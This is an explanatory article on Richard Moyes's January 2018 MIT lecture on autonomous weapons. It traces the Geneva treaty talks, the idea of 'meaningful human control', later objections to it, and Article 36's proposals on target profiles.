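# Richard Moyes's 2018 MIT lecture on autonomous weapons policy

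## The speaker, the course and the weapons debate up to January 2018

In early 2018 Richard Moyes, managing director of the British weapons-policy organisation Article 36, gave a lecture on autonomous weapon systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Once activated, such a weapon uses sensors and software to select a target and apply force to it without a further human decision. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but had not settled whether new law was needed. Moyes wanted a treaty, and Article 36 had supplied a central phrase in the talks, "meaningful human control". The phrase refers to human involvement in an attack, based on a real understanding of the weapon and the situation.

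The lecture was part of 6.S099, Artificial General Intelligence, a course run by the AI researcher Lex Fridman. MIT's notice for another talk in the series, Tenenbaum's *MIT AGI* (2018), dates the course to January 2018. The video of Moyes's *MIT AGI* talk lasts 55 minutes and 37 seconds, and audience questions start at 47:28. Fridman posted it on YouTube on 17 April 2018.

The date of the talk, 30 January 2018, is an inference. In his opening lecture, Fridman announced Moyes for "next Tuesday". A Chinese repost of the course schedule, Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程:通用人工智能* (2018), puts that lecture on Monday 22 January, which would make "next Tuesday" 30 January. The schedule dates from 10 January and does not yet list Moyes; it gives that Tuesday evening to a lecture on the Turing test. No direct confirmation of the date has been found.

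A weapons campaigner was an unusual guest for this course. In the opening lecture at MIT, Fridman promised an engineer's view of intelligence, said that human-level AI still needed a major breakthrough, and called it unconstructive to debate the effects of such AI without studying the methods behind it. But he also didn't want students to study the methods without considering their effects. He cited the making of nuclear weapons in the Second World War and called "I'm just a scientist" a flawed way of thinking. He argued that engineers should look for near-term harms that they can prevent while they are still building the system. He grouped autonomous weapons with AI safety, as topics that concern the technology's effects 10 or 20 years ahead, and told the class that there was already "a lot of agreement" about the hazards of machines that decide to kill. This fairly described the AI researchers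 who had signed open letters on the subject, but there was much less agreement among governments.

### Moyes and Article 36

Moyes began in landmine clearance. According to Article 36, he set up and managed bomb-disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, before he became director of policy at Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. The coalition campaigned against bombs that scatter many smaller bombs over an area, and it won a treaty against them in 2008. openDemocracy's *Richard Moyes* records that he led its strategy and its negotiations on definitions. He later helped to shape the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. He therefore came to MIT with long experience of arguing over which weapons a treaty should cover and how to define them.

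He ran Article 36 with Thomas Nash, another veteran of the cluster munitions campaign. The organisation was founded in 2011, according to openDemocracy's *Thomas Nash*, and is named after article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to review the legality of each new weapon, means or method of warfare. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at the organisation, explained in SafeGround's *Diplomatic Processes on Killer Robots* that reviewers check whether existing law already forbids the weapon, for instance because it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. She said the founders chose the name because campaign groups do much of the scrutiny that states perhaps ought to do themselves. Several governments would later cite these same reviews as a reason not to write a new treaty.

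Article 36's funders include the AI company DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Article 36 (2016) acknowledges a grant from the institute for its work on meaningful human control with the scholar Heather Roff and Arizona State University.

### How the weapons work

Moyes later explained the mechanism in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). A commander puts the weapon into operation in an area, which its sensors then scan. Its software compares the readings with a target profile, the pattern that triggers the use of force, such as the heat shape of a tank or the radar signature of a missile. When the readings match, the weapon fires. The commander has decided that force may occur somewhere in the area during some period, but the exact place and moment depend on what the sensors detect.

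Weapons can work this way without much intelligence, and missile defence systems already do. Moyes told the peers that he considered the use of those systems effectively controlled. He was more worried about the Harop, an Israeli "loitering munition" that can fly over an area for a long time, looking for something that fits its profile.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on American policy for these weapons, drew a similar distinction in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, a set of interviews published in July 2018. He called homing torpedoes, which date from the Second World War, semi-autonomous because they steer themselves towards a ship but the crew that fires one already knows the ship is there. He counted the Harpy, the Harop's predecessor, as one of the few true autonomous weapons in existence because it searches for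 enemy radars whose positions nobody has given it. He also complained that diplomats talked past one another because some had a Terminator in mind and others "a Roomba with a gun on it".

### The law and the forum

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three relevant duties on people who plan and order attacks. Distinction requires them to tell combatants from civilians and direct force only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precaution, set out in article 57 of the 1977 protocol, requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

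An autonomous weapon system makes each of these harder to apply. Distinction has to depend on the target profile. The commander has to weigh proportionality in advance, without knowing exactly what the weapon will strike or who will be nearby. Someone can cancel an attack only if they are watching and can still communicate with the weapon. For this reason, Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross told diplomats in 2017 that compliance might require constant supervision and a working communication link.

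Those diplomats were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, through added protocols. Its member states meet every year to decide on the next year's work, and they hold a larger review conference every five years. They decide by consensus. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the main campaign for a ban, told the Future of Life Institute that there is no vote and that everybody in the room must agree or at least not object. One government can therefore block a proposal that all the others support. The same rule applies to the treaty's working groups, and a later mandate from the United Nations (2022) requires the group on autonomous weapons to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

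### From the first ban calls to formal talks

A UN human rights investigator raised robotic weapons in a 2010 report, but diplomats did not pursue the issue for about three years. Campaigners took it up first, with Article 36 calling for a ban in March 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch (2012) and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons". The two organisations conceded that such weapons did not yet exist. They argued that machines would be unable to distinguish soldiers from civilians adequately or judge proportionality, that they would feel no compassion, and that courts would struggle to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for what a robot did. The same month, the United States became the first country to publish a policy on these weapons. *The Need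 for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, interpreted the policy as a general prohibition on their use for five to ten years, with loopholes.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched in London on 23 April 2013. Article 36 hosted the launch, which included a press conference and a talking robot opposite Parliament.

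On the same day Article 36 published a critique of British policy, and it had good reason to. A minister had told the House of Lords a month earlier that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and then called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this entirely legal, provided the system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

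Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that proportionality has no correct answer for software to find. The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, so a person has to make a moral judgement each time. This argument is stronger than the claim in *Losing Humanity* that machines could not tell soldiers from civilians, because better sensors might one day let machines make that distinction but would not settle what is proportionate. *Killer Robots* asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. "It doesn't seem a lot to ask," Moyes said in Article 36's press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

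In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, recommended national moratoria on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council, and states debated the subject there for the first time. The CCW's member states took it up in November, partly on a French initiative. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) urged delegates to ask what kind of human control over an attack counts as meaningful, and warned that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not exercise such control. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the treaty's 117 member states agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014.

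That meeting and its successors in 2015 and 2016 were informal. The mandate, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces, was "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised. In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014), Article 36 already called for a new legal instrument that would oblige states to keep meaningful human control over individual attacks and so rule out weapons that operate without it.

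In December 2016 the treaty's fifth review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a working group open to all member states, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. Despite its name, most of the group's participants are the same Geneva diplomats, joined by colleagues from their capitals and some military officers, lawyers and engineers. The task did change, because the group could explicitly consider recommendations on what states should do. In the summer of 2017, before the group had met, the heads of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, sent the CCW an open letter. According to Lawfare, they warned that these weapons could become a "third revolution in warfare" and that there was not long to act.

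The group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025) puts the number of participating countries at 86. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reports the group's conclusions that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapon systems and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. The group asked for ten more days of talks under the same mandate. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018), states agreed to two sessions in 2018 at their annual meeting later that month. The first session was due to open on 9 April, and Moyes spoke at MIT between the annual meeting and that date.

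### What states disagreed on when Moyes spoke

Most governments that had taken a position accepted that humans should keep some form of control over weapons, but they disagreed on nearly everything needed to turn this into a rule, including which weapons to discuss. At the November session, a French brigadier advised the group to consider only future machines that would escape military command altogether. Acheson (2017) reports in *Losing control*, written for a disarmament group that favours a ban, that Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland disagreed and wanted to examine all emerging systems with some degree of autonomy. Brazil and Ireland also objected to the word "lethal" in the group's title, because humanitarian law protects buildings as well as people.

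The effect of a ban depends on how broadly the weapons are defined. If the definition covers only machines of near-human understanding, no state would have to give up a weapon it owns, and the ban would not cover the sensor-triggered weapons that armies are buying. Moyes made this complaint about his own government in the July 2018 interviews. Britain had defined the weapons by their ability to understand a commander's intent, which he placed "somewhat in the realm of science fiction".

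Governments also disagreed about whether existing law was enough. France thought it was, and Russia held that the problem with humanitarian law was poor compliance and that special rules for one kind of weapon would fragment it. A British officer on one of the expert panels recommended national weapons reviews, the procedure that gave Article 36 its name, as the best way to assess these systems. Brazil answered that reviews by individual states could not set an international standard. Lawand, for the Red Cross, accepted existing law as a starting point but expected that if each state reviewed such novel weapons alone, their results would be inconsistent and some would develop the technology almost without limits.

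Some military speakers saw humanitarian benefits. An American officer from West Point argued that better information and a faster, more precise response could spare civilians when fighting in cities. Egypt asked whether biased programming might harm them instead, and Sierra Leone asked who would be held responsible for a malfunction. According to Acheson, the officer did not respond to Sierra Leone's question.

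The practical question was whether to negotiate a legally binding instrument. Nineteen countries had endorsed a ban by the day the session opened, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017). A Russian law professor on the legal panel said the CCW was not ready for binding rules because it had no agreed definition, and suggested voluntary guidelines instead. Wareham said in July 2018 that Israel, Russia and the United States had been the main obstacles at the most recent round and at earlier ones, because they called it premature to decide where the talks should lead. Under the consensus rule, any one of the three could keep negotiations from starting by objecting.

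## The lecture's argument for human control over weapons

Fridman had announced Moyes as a speaker on the legal, policy and technological aspects of banning autonomous weapons. Moyes approached a ban through the prior question of how far machines should be able to make decisions and kill people. No transcript or captions of the talk have turned up. The only written account is a short machine-made summary on Glasp, a website that condenses YouTube videos, so the detail of the argument has to come from his papers and interviews of the time. Glasp's software also wrote the questions that group his points in the summary, so they may not match the order of the talk or the questions the audience asked in the last eight minutes.

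### What autonomy offers and what it puts at risk

Moyes accepted that autonomy lets forces make decisions faster, coordinate better and expose fewer of their own people to danger. He set these military advantages against moral and legal concerns and a more general concern about risk.

The moral concern was that a "moral hazard" arises when machines make decisions to kill. Economists use that phrase for people who take more risks because somebody else bears the cost, but Moyes seems to have meant something different, judging by an interview he gave about six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017). Asked about the claim that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by choosing targets better than people do, Moyes replied that it assumes someone can accurately sort people in a war into "goodies" and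 "baddies", which he thought largely an illusion. He called it extremely dangerous to believe that machinery could deliver violence to those who deserve it with no moral hazard. Such a system would rest on "a micro bureaucracy of algorithms and labels". He said violence had to stay "messy to some extent" if people were to go on recognising it as a problem.

Moyes replies by questioning the labels that machines would need. He adds that even if the labels were right, a society that finds killing tidy may stop worrying about it. His reply doesn't show that machines would kill more civilians than soldiers do.

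The legal concern was that it was unclear how existing rules would apply when a machine makes the decision, and whether anyone could hold a machine responsible. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* adds that the weapons might change the law by encouraging interpretations that erode the protection of civilians and combatants. It also warns that weapons without adequate human control could further endanger international stability, which is probably part of what Moyes meant by risk.

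### The two premises

Moyes's fullest statement of his position before the lecture is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for the diplomats who met in Geneva in April 2016. Roff and Moyes derive the need for meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second, which restates Article 36's 2013 warning about button-pressing, is that a person who merely responds to a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

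In the first premise, Moyes reports a widely shared opinion without trying to prove it correct. That was enough for a diplomatic argument because hardly anyone disputed the opinion. In his July 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Moyes said that nobody was really proposing weapons that operate without any human control.

The second premise matters more to the argument because it rules out the easiest way to satisfy the first. A government could put a human in the loop, so that a person must act before the weapon fires, but give that person only a screen, a prompt and two seconds. Moyes called such involvement "pro forma". He wanted states to discuss the quality of the human engagement, particularly whether the person understands the situation and what their action will lead to.

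According to Roff and Moyes, diplomats tended to fixate on the word "meaningful" and missed that it only signals the need to work out what form of control is necessary. In July 2018 Moyes said he was not too attached to the word and that others spoke of "necessary" or "sufficient" control, or of human judgment. In *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), Moyes describes the phrase as a policy formulation for the core element that greater autonomy challenges.

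This starting point let governments discuss what people must continue to do without first settling how clever a machine must be to count as autonomous, a question on which they were stuck. But the phrase was less neutral than it sounded. Article 36 (2015) told an earlier meeting in Geneva that it was a way to structure debate and "certainly" not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. States that accepted the phrase were accepting a test of meaningful human control that the organisation expected would be very difficult for such weapons to meet.

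Roff and Moyes acknowledged that much remained unsettled, including whether the control applies to the technology or to the wider situation in which someone uses it, and whether engineers can program some of it into the machine. They also asked whether current practice should set the standard, since human control over existing weapons is already limited. They expected the answers to be political because states would prefer whichever formulation suited their interests.

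### What control consists of

To make the idea more specific, Roff and Moyes began with technology in general. A tool turns a user's intention into an outcome in a particular context. To judge whether the tool is under control, one has to ask what the user knows about the intention, the tool and the context. From this they derived four elements of human control.

The first concerns the technology, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Every tool breaks eventually, so designers should also make the technology "degrade gracefully", meaning that a malfunction causes a limited failure rather than a catastrophe. Transparency means that an operator can find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted as it did. The interface should suit its actual users rather than an ideal user in a laboratory.

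The second element is accurate information for the user. A perfectly reliable weapon is still out of control if the person who launches it does not know what is in the area. Predictability also depends on the setting, since a sensor that picks out tanks in a desert may perform differently in a town full of lorries. Roff and Moyes concluded that a weapon needs to come with guidance and limits on where forces may use it. They also noted that commanders get much of their information from other systems and may trust those systems too much.

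The third element is timely human action and the possibility of timely intervention. Someone has to start the process while their information is still relevant. A commander who knows that a road was empty at noon can't assume it will be empty for a strike at six in the evening. There should also be a way to stop a process that goes wrong. The paper is surprisingly permissive about this, allowing the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human" and "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days. No person can intervene within picoseconds, so human control over the fastest weapons would have to lie mostly in what people decide beforehand.

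The last element is accountability, which shapes behaviour before an attack as well as assigning blame afterwards, because people who know they will face consequences tend to take more care. Lawyers disagreed about how it would work for autonomous weapons. Some argued that a commander whose weapon committed a war crime might be guilty of recklessness at most, and Roff and Moyes observed that international law had no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities. Others feared that nobody could be held adequately accountable for the result. Roff had compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that armed forces use to locate mines. A handler who failed to train or care for such an animal properly could be guilty of dereliction of duty.

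The paper's answer was to keep treating weapons as tools. It argued that much of the confusion came from talking about them as if they were moral or legal agents. If the law requires a person to control each attack, that person must also answer for it. This relies on the other three elements, because a commander without real knowledge of what the weapon will do would be blamed for events they could not foresee. The paper mentions strict liability, which is responsibility without proof of fault, as an existing legal concept that states could build on.

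Roff and Moyes wanted these elements in place before, during and after the use of force. Designers and trainers would build in the conditions for control, commanders would exercise it in particular attacks, and courts and military discipline would deal with failures. Roff and Moyes used the word "sufficient" for all four elements but did not say how much predictability or information is enough, and they accepted that specifying the level in detail might be difficult.

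### Area, duration and the meaning of an attack

Moyes put more weight on the size of the area in which a weapon may strike, and how long it may do so, than on anything else that reduces a commander's knowledge. In July 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that people accept existing weapons that search for the heat shape of an armoured vehicle because the area is fairly small and force follows soon after the commander starts the mission. He worried that armed forces would extend the same method over larger areas and longer periods, until the commander's assessment of the likely results became "more or less meaningless".

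An invented example shows how quickly the knowledge runs out. Suppose that civilian vehicles that happen to match a weapon's target profile appear at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The number that the weapon can expect to meet is the rate multiplied by the area and by the time:

| Area searched | Duration | Matching civilian vehicles expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 10 minutes | about 0.003 |
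| 1 square kilometre | 24 hours | 0.48 |
| 400 square kilometres | 10 minutes | about 1.3 |
| 400 square kilometres | 24 hours | 192 |

In the smallest search, the weapon has roughly one chance in 300 of meeting such a vehicle, and the commander can look over the ground beforehand. In the largest, it would meet almost 200 on average. Even if the weapon carries only one warhead, the commander doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, where that vehicle will be or who will be standing next to it. The average is also less useful over the larger area, because 400 square kilometres may include both empty hills and a market town.

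The example also shows why one limit could not suit every weapon. If matching civilian objects were a thousand times rarer, as they might be for a weapon searching for warships on the open sea, the largest search would encounter about 0.2 of them. Scharre, the former Pentagon official, made a similar point in the same series of interviews. He said a missile that searches one kilometre for one minute leaves the human in control of what it hits, while one that searches 1,000 kilometres for eight hours is "a completely different kind of weapon system". But he did not know where to draw the line, and thought it would differ between tanks in a city and ships at sea. He had tried to write such guidance at the Pentagon and found it hard to turn "humans should decide the targets" into a permitted search time or sensor range.

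Moyes connected area and duration to the legal term "attack". Humanitarian law requires commanders to judge each attack, which may include several separate uses of force. Roff and Moyes read article 57 of the 1977 protocol, which addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", as requiring human beings to take precautions for each attack. They inferred that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to and makes a new legal judgment.

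The law does not say how large an attack can be. If a commander may send a weapon to destroy every tank in a province over a week and call this one attack, a single legal judgment covers all the strikes. The commander complies with the rule on paper, but no one has to consider the particular places where force will fall. Roff and Moyes therefore thought it was not enough to say that autonomous weapons must comply with existing law, because the technology could broaden the law's terms until compliance meant very little.

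They wanted the requirement for human control to keep "attack" at the tactical level, meaning particular engagements rather than the planning of a campaign or a war. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* likewise says that control at the higher levels alone is not enough. Ariel Conn, who interviewed Moyes for the Future of Life Institute, raised the same problem with him, using an example she recalled from Roff. Nobody expects a military leader to walk into a hangar and find that the planes have gone to war by themselves. Some human will always have given an order somewhere, so having a human in the chain of command is little proof of human control.

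This is the strongest part of Moyes's case because it holds however good sensors become, but it does not follow directly from existing law. Roff and Moyes conceded that it was partly an open question how close together the targets of one attack must be and how long the attack may last. Current practice suggests some boundaries, but states would have to agree to keep them.

### The ship's anti-missile system

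Moyes discussed the automated systems that protect ships from missiles. These systems have no human in the loop, because they fire without a human decision about each missile, but he thought they still involve a reasonable amount of human control.

Moyes gave several reasons why the system passes. An operator understands how it works and decides when to turn it on and off, and human commanders set the framework of the attack. These reasons closely match the elements in the 2016 paper, since the operator has information about the technology and can act in time, and humans choose the limits of the attack. The setting also helps. The system watches the sky around one ship for a narrow class of objects, so the crew can have a fair idea of what it will shoot at, and they are there to see what else is nearby.

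Moyes judges human control by how well people understand and limit the use of force. A human action before every shot does not guarantee this and is not always necessary for it. Under the second premise, a soldier who approves each strike because a screen prompts them to fails his test, while the ship's crew passes without approving individual shots. His position therefore did not amount to a ban on all weapons that select their own targets, as he later told the House of Lords explicitly.

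However, an off switch and a general understanding of the machine may not give a crew enough control when it has only seconds to interpret the machine's output. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and cases in which Patriot missiles hit friendly forces.

### Slow law, simulation and what engineers owe

Weapons technology was developing faster than the Geneva talks, and Moyes acknowledged that the talks could be slow because individual states can block them. He thought the final text was not all that mattered, because continuous pressure from campaign groups and other countries could shape the debate and somewhat constrain development in the meantime. He had made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 2017, when he told the Future of Life Institute that a ban treaty would change the legal background and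 so put more pressure on nuclear states, even if they refused to sign.

By July 2018 Moyes thought this approach was working, at least in the discussion. He told the Future of Life Institute that the April session of the Group of Governmental Experts had more or less concluded that the human element should be the focus. He hoped states would now describe in more detail what control they considered necessary, but he expected the August session to spend most of its time on procedure. He saw time outside the formal meetings as a chance to build a partnership between sympathetic governments, campaigners and perhaps companies.

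Moyes told the MIT audience that modelling can help assess what an autonomous system might do, but that it is hard to say how much information and modelling is enough. The invented example above has the same weakness, because its result depends entirely on the rate of 0.02, which somebody would have to measure in a war zone where traffic may change from day to day. A simulation can test a weapon against the situations its designers thought of, but someone must still judge whether the commander's situation is one of them.

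He also asked people who create autonomous systems to think about the consequences of their work, particularly if someone might turn it into a weapon. Roff and Moyes had related this to earlier efforts by scientists to limit the harm from their own fields. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on states to renounce nuclear weapons, but the research continued. In the 1970s biologists halted work on recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, because they feared its possible consequences.

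The 2016 paper implies fairly specific tasks for engineers: building systems that operators can question, designing interfaces that encourage responsible use, and setting clear limits on where a weapon may operate. But Roff and Moyes doubted that conscience alone would lead engineers to do this. Much of the technology has civilian uses, and military and commercial secrecy restricts public discussion of the rest. Designers also had no agreed form of human control to work towards. They argued that it might be unreasonable to expect responsible design to happen on its own until governments and the wider public demanded such a form of control.

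## Objections to the idea and how Moyes developed it after 2018

Governments had to know what "meaningful human control" required before they could demand it from engineers. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that without a definition, the phrase might be only a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Diplomats would go on to argue about the word "meaningful", or adopt the phrase and believe they had solved something.

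A strict definition carried the opposite danger. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour a ban, proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a quick way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone once it is thrown. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still counted this as meaningful control because the pilot makes an informed judgement. They preferred Article 36's demand for "adequate" information, which they took to mean enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

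Wood (2026), at Hamburg University of Technology, makes a stronger version of the objection. He argues that if a person must directly control each individual attack, no weapon may operate without someone present, so the requirement is a "ban in disguise". It would also outlaw the anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. He attributes this standard to Article 36 and Human Rights Watch.

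Moyes's general reply is that he meant the phrase to structure the debate and that the exact wording matters little. That is adequate early in a negotiation, when diplomats can usefully discuss a term before they define it, but not for a treaty, because designers and courts have to know what the rule forbids. Wood's charge relies on a stricter reading of the demand than Moyes intended. Article 36 had already accepted in its 2013 paper that one attack may include several targets, and in his MIT lecture Moyes approved of a ship's missile defences. Critics still had some reason for suspicion, because Article 36 expected that autonomous weapons would struggle to pass its test.

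Wood's account of control is close to Moyes's in practice. He imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The user can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are at home. Wood considers this weapon to be under meaningful control even though nobody can call it back. He and Moyes differ over the careless user. Wood holds that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but misuses it, whereas Moyes would say that a person who doesn't know what the force will hit lacks control. Wood's definition relies mostly on existing law to prevent bad attacks.

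### Existing law and the American standard

American policy rests on existing law too. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapon systems can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. They can exercise this judgment before launch, and "appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive supports this flexible standard with engineering requirements listed by Horowitz and Scharre, including realistic tests against opponents who adapt, limits on operating time, protection against tampering, and operator training.

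Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, defended the American approach in a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while human responsibility comes from separate rules on the use of force. Those rules implement humanitarian law and apply equally to a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile and an autonomous weapon. He added that commanders have a strong incentive to reject unreliable weapons because their own lives depend on the weapons they use. Horowitz does not find the ethical objections very persuasive if a machine hits the intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a person remains accountable.

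Schneider asked what use these rules were if a defence secretary told commanders to kill everybody on a boat. Horowitz answered that the problem would be whether the Pentagon obeys the law and would have nothing to do with AI. That is fair, but it means his defence of the rules applies only to armed forces that follow them.

Moyes (2021) replied by addressing what the law leaves out in *International law and safeguarding human control*, a talk to an online conference hosted by Austria. He argued that commanders can't make a real legal judgement about a place they know nothing about, and can't know the place unless the attack has limits in space and time. He reminded states that they had created the CCW because general rules did not deal adequately with particular weapons. He also cited the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated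 decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. He claimed only that governments had already found older rules inadequate for automated decisions, not that this law binds armies.

In Moyes's view, national weapons reviews can't make up for missing legal limits on autonomous weapons. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, raised the reviews when Moyes gave evidence to the House of Lords in June 2023. Ministry of Defence witnesses had called them a guardrail, but Browne said that only eight of the roughly 174 states bound to carry them out appeared to do so, and that Britain published nothing about its own. Moyes wanted reviews to continue. But because they test weapons against existing law, they can't enforce limits on area and duration that the law doesn't contain. They are also national and often secret, so they don't help build a common standard.

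This reply refutes the claim that responsibility alone is enough. Horowitz himself pointed out that the radar a missile is seeking may be on top of a hospital. The law identifies who is responsible for the strike but doesn't limit how long the missile may search. The reply is weaker against the view that the duty to take feasible precautions already implies such limits. When the Bishop of Coventry asked whether the law merely needed interpreting, Moyes said the proposed rules on use could be seen as "simply enabling what the law already says". His remaining argument is that states should write the limits down so that they all apply the same ones.

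### The price of asking for a ban

Scharre told the Future of Life Institute in July 2018 that the debate had started badly, with the question of whether to have a treaty. He said governments that did not want to sign one would "dig in their heels" before they knew what they were opposing. He would have begun with what people and machines are each good at, worked out what role people should have in decisions to kill, and only then chosen between a treaty and something weaker.

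He also doubted that the methods of the landmine campaign would work again. Mines and cluster munitions were maiming people every day, so campaigners could fairly blame governments for doing nothing, but the harm from autonomous weapons was still hypothetical and sounded like science fiction. He added that most earlier limits on weapons came from great powers that feared a rival's advantage.

Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave the campaign's answer in the same series. She argued that if states wait for casualties, armies will already own the weapons and will find them hard to give up. She cited the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed under the CCW in the 1990s, before the lasers were widely used.

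Moyes had started with the human role, as Scharre wanted, so Scharre's complaint applies more to the campaign Moyes belonged to than to his own argument. But Article 36 wanted a treaty from the start, and the diplomats knew it. Nobody can say whether a gentler opening would have achieved more. Scharre blamed part of the delay on "deliberate obstinacy" by states that wanted slow talks, and those states might have resisted any binding text, however campaigners introduced it.

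### When a person only approves

A more radical objection is that people may not be able to control AI-supported weapons even when they formally make the final decision. Schwarz examined such systems in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021). One is the US Army's ATLAS project, which searches sensor data and gives a tank crew a list of "objects of interest".

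Schwarz draws on psychology to argue that people who work with computers under time pressure fall back on quick, automatic reasoning. They trust the machine's answer and don't look for evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. Operators often can't see the reasons for a recommendation, and Schwarz cites a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The machine also works much faster than a person can deliberate. Training might help, but frequent software updates make it hard to form a lasting understanding of how the system behaves. Schwarz still considers meaningful human control useful as a legal minimum, but she doubts that it can secure moral responsibility.

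More recent arguments have focused on software that recommends targets to people. Wood thinks such software can reduce human judgement more than an autonomous weapon does, so a person who approves every strike may decide less than one who launches a weapon that nobody can recall. In his example, the user of an anti-tank weapon has to think in advance about targets, bystanders and limits, while an analyst who receives a recommendation starts from the machine's answer, which influences everything the analyst considers afterwards.

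Horowitz worries most about senior leaders. He told Schneider that soldiers in the field have procedures, training and incentives that limit their trust in a machine. These don't necessarily apply to the people above them, he said, who increasingly follow the war on AI-supported dashboards. Schneider said that his own coding assistant kept asking for permission, and that he approved every request until he found a setting that stopped it from asking.

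That is only an anecdote, and much of Schwarz's evidence comes from computer-aided work outside targeting. But Moyes could hardly dismiss the objection, since it applies his own point about button-pressing to people who have a whole screen of information. He accepted it in March 2026, when *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes 2026) called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules to prevent such systems from becoming the "primary basis" for decisions about life and death.

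This goes well beyond his earlier proposals. In a March 2021 Article 36 podcast, Elizabeth Minor explained that the group's proposed ban on targeting people did not cover computer-generated targets that a person then reviews, however inadequately. The 2026 demand does cover them, but it will be difficult to enforce because an officer who relied on the machine may sincerely believe the decision was their own.

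### Target profiles

Moyes addressed the vagueness of his phrase by looking at what sets a weapon off. In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy in weapons*, Moyes (2019) proposed basing rules on target profiles, the patterns that trigger a weapon, because operators also rely on them to understand what the weapon can do. For example, people lay anti-vehicle mines to destroy tanks, but the mines detect only pressure, so their profile is a weight. Both a tank and a loaded bus match that profile. Judging the danger to civilians therefore requires knowing the profile as well as the intended target.

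The longer discussion paper, Moyes (2019), in *Target profiles*, aimed to make it possible to ask "concrete boundary questions". Article 36 drew up a list that year and put it to the British government. Minor, in *Written Evidence*, repeated it to the House of Lords in April 2023. Among other things, the list asks:

- whether a profile may change after someone has activated the weapon;
- whether users may deploy a weapon without knowing which physical features trigger it, or what else might match;
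- whether a weapon that responds to both civilian and military objects may operate where the two are mixed;
- whether the user should set the number of strikes in an attack.

A government can answer each of these questions with a yes or a no, which it can't easily do when asked whether control is "meaningful".

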